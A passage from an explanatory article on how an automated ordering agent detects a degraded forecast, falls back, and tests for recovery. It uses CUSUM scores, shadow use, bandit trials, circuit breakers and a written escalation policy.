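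| Response | *c* | *s* | Better than following the forecast when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the size of orders | 0.01 | 0.04 | *b* is above 0.20 |
| Switch to the second supplier | 0.10 | 0.20 | *b* is above 0.33 |
| Use last year's sales | 0.15 | 0.15 | *b* is above 0.50 |
| Place no orders | 0.90 | −0.60 | Never |

The harm an error would do matters as much as the evidence. If a degraded forecast sometimes added a zero to its figures, and the cap therefore saved 0.99 units per order, the cap would be worthwhile even at a *b* of 1%, so it should be permanent. Halting is the worst choice for everyday orders because it leaves the shelf empty, whereas even the degraded forecast is right 60% of the time.

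Without instructions, language-model agents respond to faults in very different ways. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) recorded what three agent setups did after 1,302 calls affected by faults in MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One setup, MCPBench, called a different tool 68% of the time. The OpenAI setup most often completed the task without calling any more tools, which it did 49% of the time. In the longest loop, an agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

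*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) assigns a response to each type of fault. If a tool times out, for example, the system retries after a delay, then looks for a substitute, and escalates if there is none. Even failed attempts use part of a fixed recovery budget, so a loop of retries would eventually end. But retrying is little help against silent degradation, because a second call may well return the same wrong value.

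### Halting partway through a task

A firm that switches off its trading program can still lose money on open positions. Suppose the program holds $1 million of a stock whose price typically moves 2% a day. The firm can expect to gain or lose about $20,000 a day until someone sells. Selling might cost $1,000, so closing the position is often safer than leaving it open. But if the price feed is the faulty signal, the program needs another source, or a person, to judge what price to accept.

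FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures-industry body, calls the kill switch a last resort and notes that it may still allow orders that reduce risk. Exchanges can also cancel a trader's waiting orders automatically when the connection drops. FIA wants this to be optional because cancelling can add to risk, for example by removing a sell order that might have limited a loss.

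An agent that changes a traveller's flight has a similar problem. If its search tool fails after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one, halting leaves the traveller without a seat. The designer can avoid this by having the agent buy the new ticket first, if the old one remains refundable. More generally, a designer should mark the points where a task can safely stop. After an alarm, the agent should not start anything new, and should either continue to the next safe point or undo what it has done.

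### Shadow use

An agent that stops using a signal may not find out whether the signal has recovered. For example, a lender that distrusts a credit score and rejects every applicant who scores well never learns which of them would have repaid. Computer scientists call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*, because you can only find out whether an apple is good by biting it.

*Shadow use* avoids the problem when outcomes don't depend on what the agent does. The agent records what the signal would have advised, acts on something else, and compares the advice with the outcome. The shop's agent can save each forecast, order stock based on last year's sales, and later compare the forecast with what customers bought. The comparison fails on days when the shop runs out of stock, because sales then understate what customers wanted.

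The agent can score recovery the same way as degradation, with the signs reversed, so a correct forecast adds 0.405 and a wrong one subtracts 1.386. Suppose the shop requires 19-to-1 evidence of recovery, so the score must reach ln 19 = 2.94. If the forecasts are healthy, the score rises by 0.226 per checked outcome on average, so reaching 2.94 takes about 2.94 / 0.226 = 13 outcomes.

Using last year's sales loses 0.15 units more per order than using a healthy forecast. If the agent checks every outcome, the wait lasts 13 orders and loses about 2 units. If staff check only one order in ten, it lasts about 130 orders and loses about 20 units. Both schedules take 13 checks, so checking less often saves work only while the forecast is still bad. The shop could therefore check one order in ten until the supplier reports a repair, and every order after that.

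Evidence of 19 to 1 in favor of recovery means a 95% chance of recovery only if the agent started at even odds. If nobody has repaired anything and the agent gave recovery a one in ten chance beforehand, the same evidence still leaves a 32% chance that the forecast is degraded. A degraded forecast has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever passing a single test, but running ten separate tests could raise the chance that it passes at least one to about 42%. The agent should therefore start a new test only when it has a new reason, such as a repair.

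The fallback needs checking too. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage of Amazon's retail website in about 2001. The site showed shipping speeds from a cache, a temporary store of recent data, and its servers queried the main database directly if the cache failed. When all the caches failed at about the same time, the extra queries locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped work at warehouses around the world. AWS recommends running both the main method and the fallback continuously, and sometimes using each one's answer, so that faults show up before an emergency. Looking up last year's sales is unlikely to overload anything, but the agent should still calculate the fallback order every day to check that it works.

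### Occasional trial use

Some signals can't be tested without acting on them, because the agent sees the outcome only if it acts. The agent then has to follow the signal occasionally, even though it may still be bad. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) worked out how many mistakes a learner makes in the worst case with this kind of feedback, assuming that some rule available to the learner fits every case. If the learner always sees the right answer, its expected mistakes either stay below a fixed limit or grow in proportion to the number of decisions. If it sees the answer only when it acts, a third possibility is that they grow with the square root of the number of decisions.

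Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, show why an agent needs to schedule these trials. They study *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only for the one it chose. Over *T* steps, a good standard method tries an inferior option only about log *T* times. But a change detector also needs about log *T* observations to notice that the option has improved, so collecting them could take most of the run. They therefore force a trial of every option at regular intervals.

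The best interval balances the cost of trials against the cost of delay. Suppose the shop's agent can score only the forecasts it acts on, and it expects the fault to last *D* orders. If it follows the forecast on a share *α* of orders, each trial loses 0.15 units on average before recovery. After recovery, collecting 13 outcomes takes 13/*α* orders, and each one that uses last year's sales loses 0.15 units. The total is

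0.15(*αD* + 13/*α* − 13)

which is smallest when *α* = √(13/*D*). For a fault that lasts 1,300 orders, the agent should try the forecast on one order in ten, at a total cost of about 37 units. Shadow use with every outcome checked would cost about 2, so trials make sense only where shadow use is impossible. They should also be small and reversible, which rules out the seasonal order.

In a simulation with five options and about 100 changes over 100,000 steps, a standard method lost 14,626 units of reward compared with always choosing the best option. Adding forced trials and a detector that restarted the method after each alarm cut the loss to 4,208. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to nine kinds of bandit problem. When there are many options, the forced trials cover only a small set, chosen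 so that any detectable change affects at least one of the results. For example, if a supplier's ten feeds always fail together, an agent needs to try only one of them to detect a failure.

### The software circuit breaker

Programmers have a standard design for leaving a failed service and returning to it. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, named after an electrical switch that carries current when closed:

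1. **Closed.** Requests go through as usual while the breaker counts recent failures. Too many failures within a set period open it.
2. **Open.** The breaker blocks requests, and the program uses a fallback or reports an error. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open.
3. **Half-open.** A few requests go through as a test. A set number of successes in a row closes the breaker, and a single failure opens it again.

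Microsoft suggests lengthening the wait before retrying if the fault persists, and giving an administrator a manual override if recovery times vary widely. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools its own circuit breaker. After one successful test request, the system returns traffic to the tool gradually over several calls, so that a rush of requests doesn't overwhelm it.

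The design suits services that either work or fail visibly. Microsoft (2025) lists settings that open the breaker when 10% of at least 100 calls fail within 30 seconds, and test the service again after five seconds. If the shop applied the same 10% limit to wrong orders, a healthy forecast would have about a 55% chance of opening the breaker in any 100 orders.

The half-open test has the opposite weakness, because a degraded forecast would pass a single test 60% of the time. Requiring eight successes in a row cuts that to 1.7%, but if the agent restarts the count after each failure, a degraded forecast will reach eight in a row after about 146 tests on average. A designer can keep the three states and replace the counts with the CUSUM for opening and the 19-to-1 test for closing.

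### A stricter standard for returning

If the agent left the forecast and returned to it at the same belief, it could switch back and forth on very little evidence. At *b* = 45%, one error raises the belief to 77%, and three correct orders bring it back to 49%, so the agent would leave and return within four orders. If each switch costs three units, the round trip costs as much as making the wrong choice between forecast and fallback for 40 orders.

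Switching costs alone justify using different thresholds for leaving the forecast and returning to it. With 100 orders ahead, they raise the break-even belief for leaving to 0.60, and by the same reasoning the agent should return only when *b* is below 0.40. Responses to alarms can also interfere with the signal they are meant to correct. In Han and Qu's weather forecasts, repeated alarms kept restarting a harmful reset.

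After an alarm, the agent also has less reason to trust the forecast. The forecast's long good record counted in its favour before, but now something has probably broken, and a model built for the wrong region won't repair itself. Exchanges similarly hold an auction after a trading halt before they resume normal trading.

A strict standard doesn't always help, however. In *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?*, Gulati, Wang and Au (2026) tested an agent that normally relies on each option's full history. It can use a second estimate, based mainly on roughly the last 200 rounds, only after a betting-based test finds strong evidence that the option has changed. Even then, the recent estimate's weight depends on how much recent rewards still disagree with the full history.

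In 1,820 simulated environments where nothing changed, only one option passed the test, so the agent almost never left its default without cause. Removing the test raised average losses by 38.4% in one set of changing environments but lowered them by 7.5% in a second set based on earlier papers. An operator should therefore replay past faults to see whether the resumption standard is too slow for the signals it covers.

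### Monitoring processes that can recover

Traditional quality control often stops monitoring at the first alarm, because staff shut down the machine and fix it. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) considers processes that have to keep running, such as those in hospitals. Its method updates the probability that the process is working properly now, much as the shop's agent updates *b*, but doesn't require knowing in advance how bad each fault will be. It defines "properly" from an earlier sample of good data and keeps that definition fixed, so a long fault can't come to count as normal.

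In the main simulation, a machine ran normally for 50 observations, failed four times as often for the next 50, recovered for 50, and then failed five times as often. The table compares Ross's method with an established detector that restarts after each change, with delays measured in observations.

| | Ross's method | Established detector |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in detecting the first fault | 6.57 | 7.70 |
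| Delay in recognizing recovery | 4.56 | 5.55 |
| Delay in detecting the second fault | 5.66 | 6.33 |
| False alarms per run | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Ross's method recognized recovery faster than it detected either fault, but it used the same threshold for recovery as for faults. An agent with a stricter threshold for resuming use of the signal would have to wait longer.

A second simulation shows the effect of requiring near-certainty. The share of defective items rose gradually from 1% to 4% and fell back, with 2% as the acceptable limit. The monitor raised an alarm unless it calculated at least a 98.5% probability that the rate was acceptable. It flagged the rise above 2% almost immediately, but took about 12 batches of 500 items to detect the recovery and missed it in 4.8% of runs. It also raised about 1.6 alarms per run before the rate reached 2%. Lowering the required probability to 50% reduced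 these early alarms to about 0.26 per run, but delayed detection by about three batches.

The method depends on what its designer expects a fault to look like. When failures became rarer instead of more frequent, it missed the first change in 77% of runs. With only five observations of normal operation and a vague initial estimate, it missed the first fault in 19% of runs. An operator therefore needs to save a good sample of normal operation before anything goes wrong.

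### A written policy for the shop

The shop should write its policy before the first alarm and change the numbers only when no alarm is active. Otherwise, someone under pressure can relax the test to get the forecast back. The policy below assumes that the shop can check every order.

When the agent resumes using the forecast, it also starts the CUSUM at 3.45, half the threshold, instead of at zero. If the forecast is still degraded, the next alarm then comes after about 11 orders instead of 22. For a healthy forecast, the head start adds at most about a 3% chance of a false alarm.

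| Part | Policy |
|---|---|
| Measure | Compare every forecast with sales. Add 1.386 to the CUSUM score for an error and subtract 0.405 for a correct forecast, but never let the score fall below zero. |
| Threshold | Raise an alarm at 6.91. Reject any forecast that is out of date, incomplete or negative, whatever the score. |
| Response | Base everyday orders on last year's sales, hold the seasonal order, and keep recording the forecasts. Leave orders already placed unless the buyer cancels them. At all times, block any order more than twice as large as last year's biggest. |
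| Contact | Alert the buyer with the evidence and the actions taken. If the buyer doesn't reply within two hours, alert the shop manager. |
| Deadline | The buyer decides on the seasonal order by 5 p.m. on the day before the supplier needs it. If nobody decides, order last year's quantity. |
| Resumption test | Start when the supplier reports a repair or the buyer finds that the cause was temporary. From zero, add 0.405 for each correct forecast and subtract 1.386 for each error. Return everyday orders to the forecast at 2.94. At −2.94 the forecast fails, and another test needs a new repair. |
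| After the return | Start the CUSUM at 3.45. The buyer approves any seasonal order until the agent has placed 30 everyday orders without an alarm. |
| If it doesn't recover | After 60 days without a successful test, the buyer looks for another supplier. |
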